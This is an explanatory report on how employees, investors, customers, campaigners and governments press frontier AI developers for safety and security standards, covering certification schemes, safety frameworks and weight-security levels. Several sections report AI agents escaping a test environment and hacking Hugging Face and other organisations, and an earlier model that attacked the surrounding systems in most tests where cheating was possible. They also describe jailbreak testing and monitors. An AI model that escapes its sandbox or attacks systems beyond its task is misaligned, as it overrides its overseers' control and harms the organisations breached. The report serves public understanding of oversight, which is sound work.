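# How workers, investors, customers and civil society press AI companies for higher safety and security standards

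## Who can press AI companies, and for what

AI companies decide, within legal limits, how thoroughly to test a system before release, how closely to guard it and how much to tell the public about both. People outside a company's management often want it to do more. Employees sign letters, shareholders file proposals, large customers write conditions into contracts, and campaigners try to embarrass companies with bad records. Most of this pressure falls on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

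A *stakeholder* is anyone who can affect a company or is affected by it. *Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021) narrows this to people who can act. This leaves out future generations, who have a large stake in AI but can't influence a company today.

Stakeholders' demands vary widely in how much they bind a company. A company that announces it will test every new model for dangerous hacking ability before release has made a *voluntary commitment*, a public promise that no law or contract obliges it to keep. A *standard* is a written set of requirements or practices against which others can check a company or product. For hacking ability, it might specify which tests to run and what result counts as a pass. *Certification* is a third party's written statement that a company, product or process meets a named standard. In an *audit*,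 outsiders with access to non-public information examine whether a company's claims and practices hold up, which demands more of the company than making a promise does.

The demands also divide into safety and security, and a company can do well on one and badly on the other. Safety is about harm the system itself does, such as helping a user build a weapon or taking destructive actions nobody asked for. Security is about people stealing the system or tampering with it. The most valuable target for theft is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model.

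Both kinds of demand grew in 2026, largely because of one event. In July, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. This was both a safety failure at OpenAI and a security breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI called it an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with a contractor from the research group Redwood Research, and METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in late August. METR's president later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 took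 part in the break-in (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its Claude models had hacked into three organisations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. Within weeks, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed a letter about the pace of development. In late September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in a California court over the break-in, Liu reported. Unease was already widespread before any of this came out. In a June survey, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly.

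### The actors and their leverage

Cihon and colleagues list nine kinds of actor that can influence an AI company. Managers are one of the nine and make the decisions, so the other eight have to give them a reason to act.

| Actor | What it can withhold or impose | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Company policy, release reviews, pay that depends on following the rules | Published principles may never reach daily practice |
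| Workers | Scarce skills; leaks, petitions, walkouts | Reprisals; a growing supply of skilled people |
| Investors | Capital; votes on resolutions and directors; lawsuits | Resolutions seldom bind; founders at some companies hold most of the votes |
| Corporate partners and competitors | Contracts, supplies and insurance cover; rivals can take market share | The AI company is often the stronger party; insurers struggle to price new or extreme risks |
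| Industry consortia | Shared best practices and standards | They can also lobby for the industry at the public's expense |
| Nonprofits | Research, publicity, coalitions | Shortage of money, some of which comes from AI companies |
| The public | Custom, protest, votes | Switching is a nuisance; many of the issues are arcane |
| The media | Exposure | Shrinking budgets; little view inside without a whistleblower |
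| Governments | Rules, fines, taxes, purchasing | Slow lawmaking and patchy enforcement |

Much of this leverage depends on AI workers being scarce, which can change. In 2021 there were too few AI scientists and engineers, so management had reason to listen to those it employed. Cihon and colleagues warned that this leverage could fade if universities trained more people or demand fell. They did not consider that AI might do some of the work. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. That could weaken the bargaining position of ordinary programmers, and could strengthen that of the few people who direct the research. It is hard to tell from outside which effect is larger.

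The public also has little leverage over the stages of AI development where some of the worst risks now arise. Customers and journalists mostly see finished products, and Cihon and colleagues noted that research and early development draw much less attention. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were in an internal test, and one of the models involved had not been released. Customers can't boycott a model that nobody sells yet, so employees, investors, auditors and governments are the ones with a realistic chance of influencing that stage of the work.

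### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 distinction between exit and voice helps in comparing these groups. People unhappy with an organisation can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it by complaining or proposing something better (voice). An engineer who resigns, a fund that sells its shares and a business that switches suppliers all choose exit. A petition, a shareholder resolution and a complaint to an account manager are forms of voice.

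Exit hurts a company only as much as the person leaving is hard to replace. It is also often expensive for the person who leaves. Users have to learn a new product and move their data, and on some services they leave behind the other people who made it worth using. Voice is cheaper in that sense but exposes employees to reprisal, and management can ignore it. It carries more weight when the speaker could plausibly leave. (Somebody who has already resigned has used up that threat, and there is one critic fewer in the building.)

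Most campaigners never worked for the company they are pressing or bought anything from it, so they have nothing of their own to withdraw. They can instead persuade customers, recruits and investors to withdraw, or attract enough public attention that management worries those groups might.

The aftermath of the Hugging Face break-in is a small example of voice. Within days, AI executives were publicly asking OpenAI for details, and the company answered that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete, Fortune (2026) reported. It gave no date, but the findings appeared on August 26, alongside OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI might well have published them without the executives' requests, since senators and reporters were asking too. The effect of pressure is generally hard to judge because outsiders have to guess what the company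 would have done without it.

### What a refusal costs

Managers sometimes concede to critics because they come to agree with them. When they don't agree, they often concede because they expect refusing to harm the company more than complying would.

Earlier research on protest used the same idea. Luders (2012), in the *Conclusion* to a book on the American civil rights movement, argues that the relative size of two costs broadly predicts how a target will respond. Turner and De Fazio, who review that work, call them disruption costs and concession costs. A target tends to give in when disruption costs are high and concession costs are low, and to resist when the reverse is true. The evidence comes from the 1960s, so it supports the logic of the model but doesn't show how large these costs are in AI.

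A formal theory of activism, *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, breaks a campaign into a demand, a promised reward for meeting it and a threat of harm for rejecting it. In a simplified version, let C be the cost of complying and R the value of the reward, such as good publicity or a new contract. Let D be the damage the campaign could do, and p the chance, in management's judgement, that it will do that damage if the company refuses. A company that refuses runs the risk of the damage and forgoes the reward, so it concedes when

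p × D + R > C

In an example with invented numbers, campaigners ask a developer to commission an outside audit of its next model and to hold the release until the auditors finish. The audit costs $10 million and the delay costs $50 million, including $40 million in business lost to rivals, so C, the cost of agreeing, is $60 million. Management thinks a customer boycott would cost $200 million but gives it only a 20% chance, and values the good publicity from an audit at $5 million. The expected cost of refusing is therefore 0.2 × $200 million + $5 million = $45 million, which is less than C, so the company refuses.

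The campaigners can now either make their threat more believable or ask for less. They could, for example, get two large customers to promise publicly that they will leave. If that raises the chance of a boycott to 35%, refusing costs the company $75 million and it gives in. Alternatively, they could ask for an audit after release, which causes no delay and costs $10 million. The company would agree to that at once, even with the chance of a boycott at the original 20%. This helps explain why so many concessions are reports, committees and statements of principle.

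The formula assumes that conceding makes the threat go away. If the boycott would go ahead regardless, giving in does not protect the company from it, so campaigners have to be able to call off a boycott as well as start one. The formula also leaves out precedent. A management that expects every concession to bring a larger demand will count some of those future costs in C.

King (2011) points out that corporations, compared with states, leave decisions to a small group of managers, and expects disruptive tactics to matter especially in corporations for that reason. In a case described by Baron (2003), Greenpeace campaigned directly against Coca-Cola's use of HFCs, a family of greenhouse gases, in refrigeration. Facing the prospect of international media attention, the company announced that it would stop using them by the 2004 Olympics. Baron calls this private politics, meaning an attempt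 to change what a company does without going through a government. Coca-Cola had an unusually famous brand to protect and could meet the demand while still selling the same drink. Asking a frontier AI developer to delay its main product is a much bigger demand.

### Why rivals matter

If every competitor in the invented example also had to wait for an audit, the company would no longer lose $40 million in business to them. Its cost of complying would fall from $60 million to $20 million. With the same campaign and the same audit, the original weak boycott threat, worth $45 million with the publicity, would now exceed that cost.

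The same calculation works against anyone who presses a single firm. The more intense the race, the more ground a cautious firm loses to rivals, and the stronger the pressure needed to outweigh that loss. Employees who signed the July letter acknowledged that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Axios called the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Resigning on grounds of conscience runs into the same problem, because a researcher who moves to another frontier developer takes valuable skills to a competitor that may be no more careful.

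Competition sometimes helps, because customers may prefer the safer product and one company's concession can make the next one easier. In 2020 IBM announced that it would stop selling facial recognition technology to law enforcement agencies, and Amazon and Microsoft did the same shortly afterwards. Microsoft's president explicitly mentioned the other two companies. Cihon and colleagues caution that each company might have acted on its own, since the announcements came during nationwide protests over police violence. The case is also much easier than frontier AI, where a company would be holding back the product its future depends on.

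This suggests pressing all the leading developers at once, or pressing for rules that bind them all. It may also explain why a company would ask for regulation. A company that expects to spend the money anyway is better off if its rivals spend it too, and better off still if it helps write the rules. In September 2026, OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, according to *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026).

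The problem also extends to other countries. Liu reported that at the Senate hearing in September, Joni Ernst of Iowa argued that China would not pause if the United States did. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so severely, would let rogue agents operate unchecked in its own economy. Even companies that wanted to slow down together would need a way to verify that the others were doing so, and the employees' letter asked the US government to help develop one.

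### Pressure or law

Many advocacy groups think that outside pressure is a poor substitute for law. CDT's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023), which a group of organisations and researchers issued around the UK's AI Safety Summit, called for enforceable mandates in place of voluntary measures. It cited cars, aerospace and the life sciences as industries in which regulation had made products safe without stopping innovation. Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026), which dozens of groups signed ten days after OpenAI's disclosure, argued that an alliance AI companies had just formed was inadequate because a voluntary body can't compel anyone to join, set uniform standards or hold members to account when they fail.

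The METR investigation illustrates the complaint. *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow down* (Carson, 2026) points out that OpenAI chose whether to allow the investigation and set its timeline and scope. Carson, who runs the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed a later agreement by the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to give independent evaluators ongoing access. But he asked whether oversight of such powerful systems should depend on promises at all. It's a fair question, because a company can withdraw a promise when it becomes harder to keep, which is likely to be when the promise matters.

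The main argument for outside pressure is that legislation is slow. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" and a bill for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Seven weeks later, LaCasse judged that the chance of any AI safety law before the November elections might be remote. California had moved faster, but its new laws set dates of January 2028 for independent assessment of frontier models and January 2029 for a register of AI auditors. Developers will probably release and replace several generations of models before then. Cihon and colleagues call the delay between a technology and the government's response the "pacing problem", and think it creates a clear role for everyone outside government, if only an interim one.

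Lawmakers also have few measures they could require. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece supporting a House bill that would license private verifiers, notes that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to call a frontier model safe. A law could not require a test that establishes safety until someone develops one.

Legal penalties, like boycotts, can fail because the company can afford the loss. Facebook settled with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2011 over accusations that it had broken its own privacy policy, but the violations continued. In 2019 it settled again, for $5 billion. Its profit that year was nearly $18.5 billion, so Cihon and colleagues suggest that a company could treat even a record penalty as a cost of doing business.

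The two approaches are less opposed than their advocates sometimes suggest. Regulators and courts sometimes accept compliance with an industry standard as sufficient, and legislators tend to draw on existing standards when they write binding rules. A requirement that customers or employees win from a few companies now could later end up in a statute, even if it is weak, so stakeholders have good reason to care about exactly what a standard requires.

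## Standards an AI company can be certified against

Most of the leading AI companies already hold certificates. In an opinion piece for the think tank CEPA, Anda Bologa lists Amazon's cloud arm AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Stakeholders who simply ask a company to "get certified" may therefore receive a certificate the same day that may have little to do with their concerns. A certificate's value depends on who audited the company, what the standard requires and which parts of the company the audit covered.

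### How a company gets a certificate

ISO and IEC, two non-governmental organisations in Geneva that publish technical standards, wrote ISO/IEC 42001 in a joint committee and released it in December 2023. As is usual, private certification bodies inspect companies, rather than ISO or IEC.

National bodies such as ANAB in the United States and UKAS in Britain check certifiers and auditors and grant *accreditation*, which is official recognition that they are competent. AWS says that Schellman, a certification firm accredited by ANAB, examined it for its certificate, and that every country with a member in the international forum of accreditors to which ANAB belongs recognises the result. In a companion standard numbered 42006, ISO/IEC (2025) added requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, on top of the general rules for certifiers. The added requirements cover matters such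 as auditors' technical competence, conflicts of interest and how to calculate the length of an audit.

Those AI-specific rules, ISO/IEC 42006, appeared in July 2025, after the first certificates had been issued. ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to the audit firm Sensiba. AWS announced its certificate that November, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. These early certificates still have some value because the general rules already applied, but the auditors had no agreed account of what an AI auditor needs to know. AWS passed a follow-up audit in November 2025 with no findings.

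A company seeking certification first chooses the scope of the certificate, meaning which activities and products it will cover. It then builds a management system consisting of a policy, named people with responsibilities, a method for assessing risks, and records of all this. The certifier audits the company in two stages. Auditors first review the documents, including a "statement of applicability", which lists the safeguards the company uses and justifies leaving out others. They then interview staff and sample records to check whether people do what the documents describe.

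Auditors call a failure to meet a requirement a nonconformity. The company must correct serious nonconformities before it can be certified, but needs only a credible plan for correcting minor ones. Someone at the certifier who took no part in the audit then decides whether to grant the certificate. Salesforce's *ISO 42001:2023* explains that certificates last three years, with a smaller "surveillance" audit every year. A fuller renewal audit takes place at the end of the three years. Until then, the certifier can suspend the certificate, withdraw it or narrow its scope.

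Complaints give outsiders a small amount of influence over certified companies, and campaigners could use them more. Certifiers must have a complaints procedure, and under the general rules a complaint about a certified company can lead to an audit at short notice. An employee or customer with evidence that a company ignores its own AI policy can write to the certifier named on its certificate.

### What each standard covers

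The standards and frameworks that companies mention most often differ in what they examine and how much checking they involve. "Catastrophic risk" in the table means harm on the scale of mass deaths, such as from a weapon that an AI system helped build.

| Standard | Subject | Who checks | How often | Catastrophic risk | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How a company manages AI | Accredited certifier, under ISO/IEC 42006 | Yearly, with renewal every three years | Only as far as the company's own risk assessment includes it | In wide use |
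| ISO/IEC 27001 | How a company manages information security | Accredited certifier | Yearly, with renewal every three years | Indirectly, by making theft harder within the scope | In wide use |
| SOC 2 | Controls on security and, if the company chooses, privacy and other topics | Accounting firm | Type 1 on one date; Type 2 over a period, usually repeated | Indirectly, as for ISO/IEC 27001 | In wide use; gives a report, not a certificate |
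| IEEE CertifAIEd | Ethics of a particular AI product | Assessor trained by IEEE; IEEE issues the mark | When a company applies for a product | No criteria of its own | Available; not on OpenAI's or Anthropic's lists |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of a particular AI agent | Approved auditor, plus attack tests | Tests every quarter, controls every year | Yes, guardrails against catastrophic misuse | New and in use |
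| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Advice on finding and handling AI risks | Nobody; the company applies it | No fixed interval | Partly, in a companion document on generative AI | Voluntary; no official certificate |
| European standards for the AI Act | Legal duties of providers of "high-risk" systems | Often the provider, sometimes an official outside body | As the law requires | Not their main subject | First one out in July 2026 |

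ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many of the important choices to the company. The text of the standard, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), requires a company to assess how its AI could affect individuals, groups and societies, and to set its own criteria for separating acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. Google Cloud acknowledges in *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page for customers, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

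Suppose two developers each find that a new model gives a beginner some help in making a dangerous pathogen. One had decided in advance that any measurable help is unacceptable, so it holds the model back. The other had set a higher threshold, so it records the finding, adds a filter and releases the model. Both could keep their certificates, provided each followed its own procedure and can show the records.

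The standard gives stakeholders a formal place in the process. Its fourth clause requires a company to identify its "interested parties", including anyone who perceives themselves to be affected, and find out what they require. The company then decides which of those requirements its management system will address. A campaign group or a union could reasonably ask to see how the company dealt with its demand, but the company can answer that it considered the demand and left it out.

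ISO/IEC 27001 applies the same structure to information security. The company assesses how its data could be lost or stolen, chooses safeguards and keeps checking them. SOC 2 comes from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A SOC 2 Type 2 report is more informative than a certificate because the accountants describe what they tested over several months and where controls failed. Customers can usually read the report, but the public can't. Neither scheme specifies how strong an attacker the company must be able to stop, which is the main thing one would want to know about how it protects model weights.

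Two schemes certify a product instead of a company. CertifAIEd, run by the engineers' association IEEE, has criteria for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy. These criteria are better suited to a hiring tool than to a model that can find software flaws. AIUC-1 is newer and tests AI agents. Schellman says certification involves thousands of scenarios that try to make the agent misbehave. Sensiba says the standard changes every quarter to keep up with new capabilities and incidents.

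AIUC-1 is also the only certifiable scheme in the table with an explicit requirement about catastrophe. According to CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1*, companies must "implement or document guardrails" against catastrophic misuse and against use in cyberattacks. The "or" weakens the requirement, because documenting a guardrail is much easier than building one that works. AIUC, the company behind the standard, also runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents.

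The NIST framework, from the US government's standards institute, is advice. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), and a companion document from 2024 lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks of generative AI. A company can truthfully say it "aligns with NIST" even if nobody has checked. A stakeholder who wants the claim checked has to specify who will check it and against which parts of the framework.

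In March 2026 Europe's standards bodies adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged as a European standard, but a company certified against it doesn't necessarily comply with the EU's AI Act. In July 2026 they published a separate standard meant for showing compliance with the Act. It covers how providers of high-risk systems (those in sensitive areas such as hiring or credit) organise and document quality control. Once the European Commission formally recognises this standard, a company that follows it will be presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act unless a regulator shows otherwise.

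CEPA adds that the EU has postponed some of the most demanding duties for high-risk systems until 2027 and 2028, which weakens the incentive to adopt the standards early. The standards would also do little about the worst risks from frontier AI, because the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

### Who holds which certificates

AI companies disclose which certificates and audit reports they hold, usually on pages for business customers. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type 1 and Type 2 reports for its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. In its announcement of the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Anthropic (2025) named Schellman as the certifier and ANAB as the accreditor. OpenAI also has ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and a SOC 2 Type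 2 report.

Google has ISO/IEC 42001 certification for its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Google Cloud (2026) lists its certified services by product and marks some "ISO 27001 only", so a buyer can't assume that every product with Gemini in its name has the same certifications.

Other certificates belong to companies that host models, whether or not they also build them. Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the scope of its certification. According to Enterprise AI World's *Microsoft’s Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot Achieve ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, Microsoft also obtained certification for a service that offers OpenAI's models to customers. AWS's 2024 certificate covered four services, including Bedrock, through which customers rent models from several developers. These certificates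 cover how Microsoft and Amazon run their services, so customers can't use them to judge how carefully the original developer trained a model.

The scope of IBM's certificate, by contrast, names a family of models. Gauthier and Leist announced in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001* that the certificate covers the management system behind IBM's Granite models.

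CEPA's piece lists six certificate holders, and Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not among them. They may still be certified, and their customers and investors can easily ask whether they are.

### Reading a scope statement

OpenAI's certificates are useful examples because their scopes differ. OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the company's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate as covering the information security management system for its API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), dated July 28, also puts ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers and the coding assistant Codex in scope. All of these are listed as enterprise products. The list does not include the versions of ChatGPT that individuals use, the computers on which OpenAI trains its models or the environments in which it tests them.

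This is a large gap for anyone worried about theft of model weights. When a model is offered through the API, its weights are on the servers behind it, and an auditor of that service would plausibly ask who can access them. Before that, the weights are on the machines used for training, and a model that OpenAI has not released may exist only on internal machines. OpenAI may protect those machines just as well or better, but the published scope gives outsiders no grounds for believing that it does.

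The Hugging Face break-in began in an internal test environment. OpenAI's latest SOC 2 report covers July 2025 to June 2026, a period that ended shortly before the break-in became public. The report concerns business products, so a customer who read it closely would have learned nothing about whether agents could escape from a test.

The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has a much wider scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* lists it as "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as both AI producer and AI provider. In the standard, producers include developers, designers, testers and evaluators, so the scope seems to include training and testing. It is unclear whether "models" includes unreleased ones.

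The standard also has a role for AI customers, which includes users, but OpenAI doesn't mention it. This could matter because a developer whose own staff use AI agents to write code and run experiments is a heavy user of AI, often of models stronger than any it sells. If the certificate leaves out that role, the auditors had no duty to ask how the company supervises those agents.

A one-line summary on a website isn't enough to settle such questions, but the certificate and the statement of applicability can help. OpenAI lists an ISO statement of applicability on its portal. A customer or investor negotiating with a company could ask for both documents, then ask in writing whether the scope includes training, internal testing and internal use.

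### A managed process and a safe product

Product safety certification tests the product itself. A certifier of child car seats, for example, straps a seat to a sled, crashes it and measures how far the dummy's head moves, then passes or fails the seat. A management-system auditor checks whether the manufacturer has a procedure for designing seats, follows it and investigates complaints. A manufacturer with good procedures will probably make better seats, but the audit doesn't include a crash test.

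EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2026) confirms that Google Cloud's quality management meets ISO 9001, the best-known management-system standard. According to its small print, auditors work only from samples, so the certificate gives no assurance about how well the company performs. Google isn't allowed to use it to label products. Similarly, Bologa points out that ISO/IEC 42001 can't guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Claude.

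*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) implies that certifying the models themselves requires four other layers first. These are a law or policy that sets the aim, a standard with detailed requirements, an agreed procedure for assessing each requirement, and tools and measures for carrying out the assessment. The middle layers exist for some narrow properties. For example, there are published methods for measuring how accurately a system classifies things and for assessing whether a neural network withstands deliberate attempts to fool it. No comparable procedure with an agreed pass mark exists for a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, or for an agent's tendency to break out of a test.

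The Certification Working Group's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024), based on two years of work by experts from companies, universities and elsewhere, argues that early AI management standards never settled what they were for: "is it safety? Trustworthiness? Efficiency? Profit?" The group thinks governments have to decide, because standards committees lack the legitimacy. Until someone does, certifiers may look for different things, and buyers can't compare the results.

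AIUC-1 comes closer to a crash test because its testers attack the actual agent, but that agent is usually a business product built on another company's model. For example, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc* (2026) records an AIUC-1 entry for a company whose software helps audit and advisory firms with their work. The results of attacking that software are useful to its customers, but they give little information about what the underlying model could do when used elsewhere, and none about how the model's developer protects the weights.

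Process certification has an advantage over testing because a good procedure for deciding whether to release a model can outlast many models. A test result applies to only one version, and developers replace models every few months. Stakeholders could ask for both separate tests of each new model and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate whose scope explicitly includes training and internal use, with risk criteria that the company publishes.

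### Whether certification changes anything

Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues (2021), in *AI Certification*, explain why certificates might work. A seller of AI knows far more than a buyer about how carefully it built the system. Buyers who can't tell careful sellers from careless ones won't pay extra for care, so a company that spends money on it only raises its own costs. A credible certificate narrows this knowledge gap, which rewards careful companies and gives others a reason to improve.

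A certificate helps buyers tell careful AI companies from careless ones only if a careless company would find it hard to get. Six of the biggest AI providers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a large buyer can't learn much from the fact that one of them has it. The buyer might still learn something by comparing the scopes of their certificates.

The 2021 paper identifies two ways in which certification fails. A company can hold the certificate without implementing the requirements, for example by writing documents for the auditor that its engineers never open. Or it can implement every requirement and still not achieve the standard's aim, because the requirements were the wrong ones. Better auditing helps only with the first problem, and the second is probably the bigger worry with catastrophic risk.

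The measured evidence comes from other industries. In *Quality Management and Job Quality*, Levine and Toffel (2010) compared California companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar companies that did not, in a matched sample of nearly 1,000. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Injury rates fell only slightly, and the total cost of injuries didn't fall. That isn't surprising, because ISO 9001 is about consistent quality for customers. Matching can't rule out that companies that were already improving were more likely to adopt the standard.

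*Do Safety Management System Standards Indicate Safer Operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) estimates that certification to OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety standard, cut injuries and illnesses at American workplaces by about a fifth. OHSAS 18001 has the same general structure as ISO/IEC 42001. The estimate combines certifiers' records with official injury data, and it allows for the fact that workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to seek certification in the first place.

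Similarly, *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied more than 3,700 American facilities and found that joining ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart, improved their compliance with government regulations.

These results suggest that management-system certificates are more than paperwork, but apply only partly to frontier AI. Workplace injuries are common enough for a factory to count them, change something and count again. Official rules define which injuries it must record, and it can't decide for itself that a broken arm is acceptable. An AI developer under ISO/IEC 42001 writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and has no yearly count of the worst outcomes to learn from. The evidence is therefore more encouraging for frequent, visible failures, such as leaks of customer data or agents that exceed their instructions, than for a catastrophe that has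 not happened yet.

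## Safety frameworks and security levels for the most capable models

A company can keep the risk criteria behind its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate private, but the leading frontier developers publish some of theirs in a *safety framework*, a policy that names the dangers the developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches certain thresholds. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these policies later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

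Safety frameworks deal mainly with what a model can do. Stakeholders can use the five *security levels* that the research organisation RAND proposed in 2024 to judge how well a company guards its model weights.

### What a safety framework contains

A usable framework has five parts: a danger, a test for it, a threshold, a safeguard that the developer must have in place once a model reaches the threshold, and someone who decides whether the safeguard is good enough. If any part is missing, outsiders have little to hold the company to. For example, a company that says only "We test for biological risks" hasn't committed to act on the results.

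OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it could plausibly kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be measurable and something older tools could not cause.

OpenAI sets two thresholds for each danger, High and Critical. A High model significantly increases an existing risk, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, while a Critical model creates a new kind of risk. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

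At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards a model needs. Management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" decide. They need approval from the board and from a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, if their case relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose the same risks anyway. Outside reviewers can comment at both companies but have no vote.

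### Astra and the Critical threshold

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) defines the threshold in almost the same words as the 2025 framework. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws (ones the software's makers don't know about) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. OpenAI worried that one person with such a model could hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

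OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, describes the tests of Astra. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Since Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did far better than the company's previous model, and it also found and used two flaws nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and operating system. It built one attack that could run commands on a computer as soon as the browser opened a file, and another that turned an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, the first model it had rated so highly.

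For a Critical model, the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had not specified these in advance, so it would have to decide how much protection was enough while holding back a very valuable model.

After August 7, OpenAI paused internal uses of Astra that did not meet new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that many of those uses were still on hold, along with the company's largest planned training run, but that some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls. The large run restarted on August 28. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks, but its September account ties that pause to the Hugging Face break-in, so it is hard to say how much delay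 the threshold alone caused.

Whether this counts as a halt depends on how one reads the rule. On a strict reading, OpenAI should have stopped development completely until it had written a Critical standard. OpenAI could answer that in early August it had only failed to rule out Critical, and that the work it continued already met the new controls. The rule doesn't specify whether a suspicion is enough to trigger it, and stakeholders should look for gaps like this before a model reaches a threshold.

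OpenAI trained Astra to refuse dangerous requests more often, added monitors that can stop an agent mid-task, and restricted the strongest cyber functions to a small group of testers. In tests with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the previous model. To check whether Astra would behave like the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks with tempting ways to cheat. The previous model tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra did so in none.

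These are large improvements, but OpenAI had not published a passing refusal rate in advance, so outsiders could not tell whether 91.5% was enough. The company decided that the safeguards taken together "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported the release on September 4, four weeks after the first warning.

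The episode also produced a rare public estimate of the resources a safeguard requires. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Anyone who asks another developer for similar monitoring can use this figure as a rough guide to how much computing power it would need.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, grades protection by the strongest attacker it should usually stop. ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 leave this information out. The attacker budgets below are RAND's rough figures for a single operation.

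| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough means of the attacker | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, $1,000 | Strong passwords, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One skilled person, a few weeks, $10,000 | Two-step sign-in, quick repair of known flaws |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | About ten experts, several months, $1 million | Weights kept on a few monitored systems; very few staff with access; checks on insiders |
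| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | About 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware that keeps weights encrypted even while the model runs |
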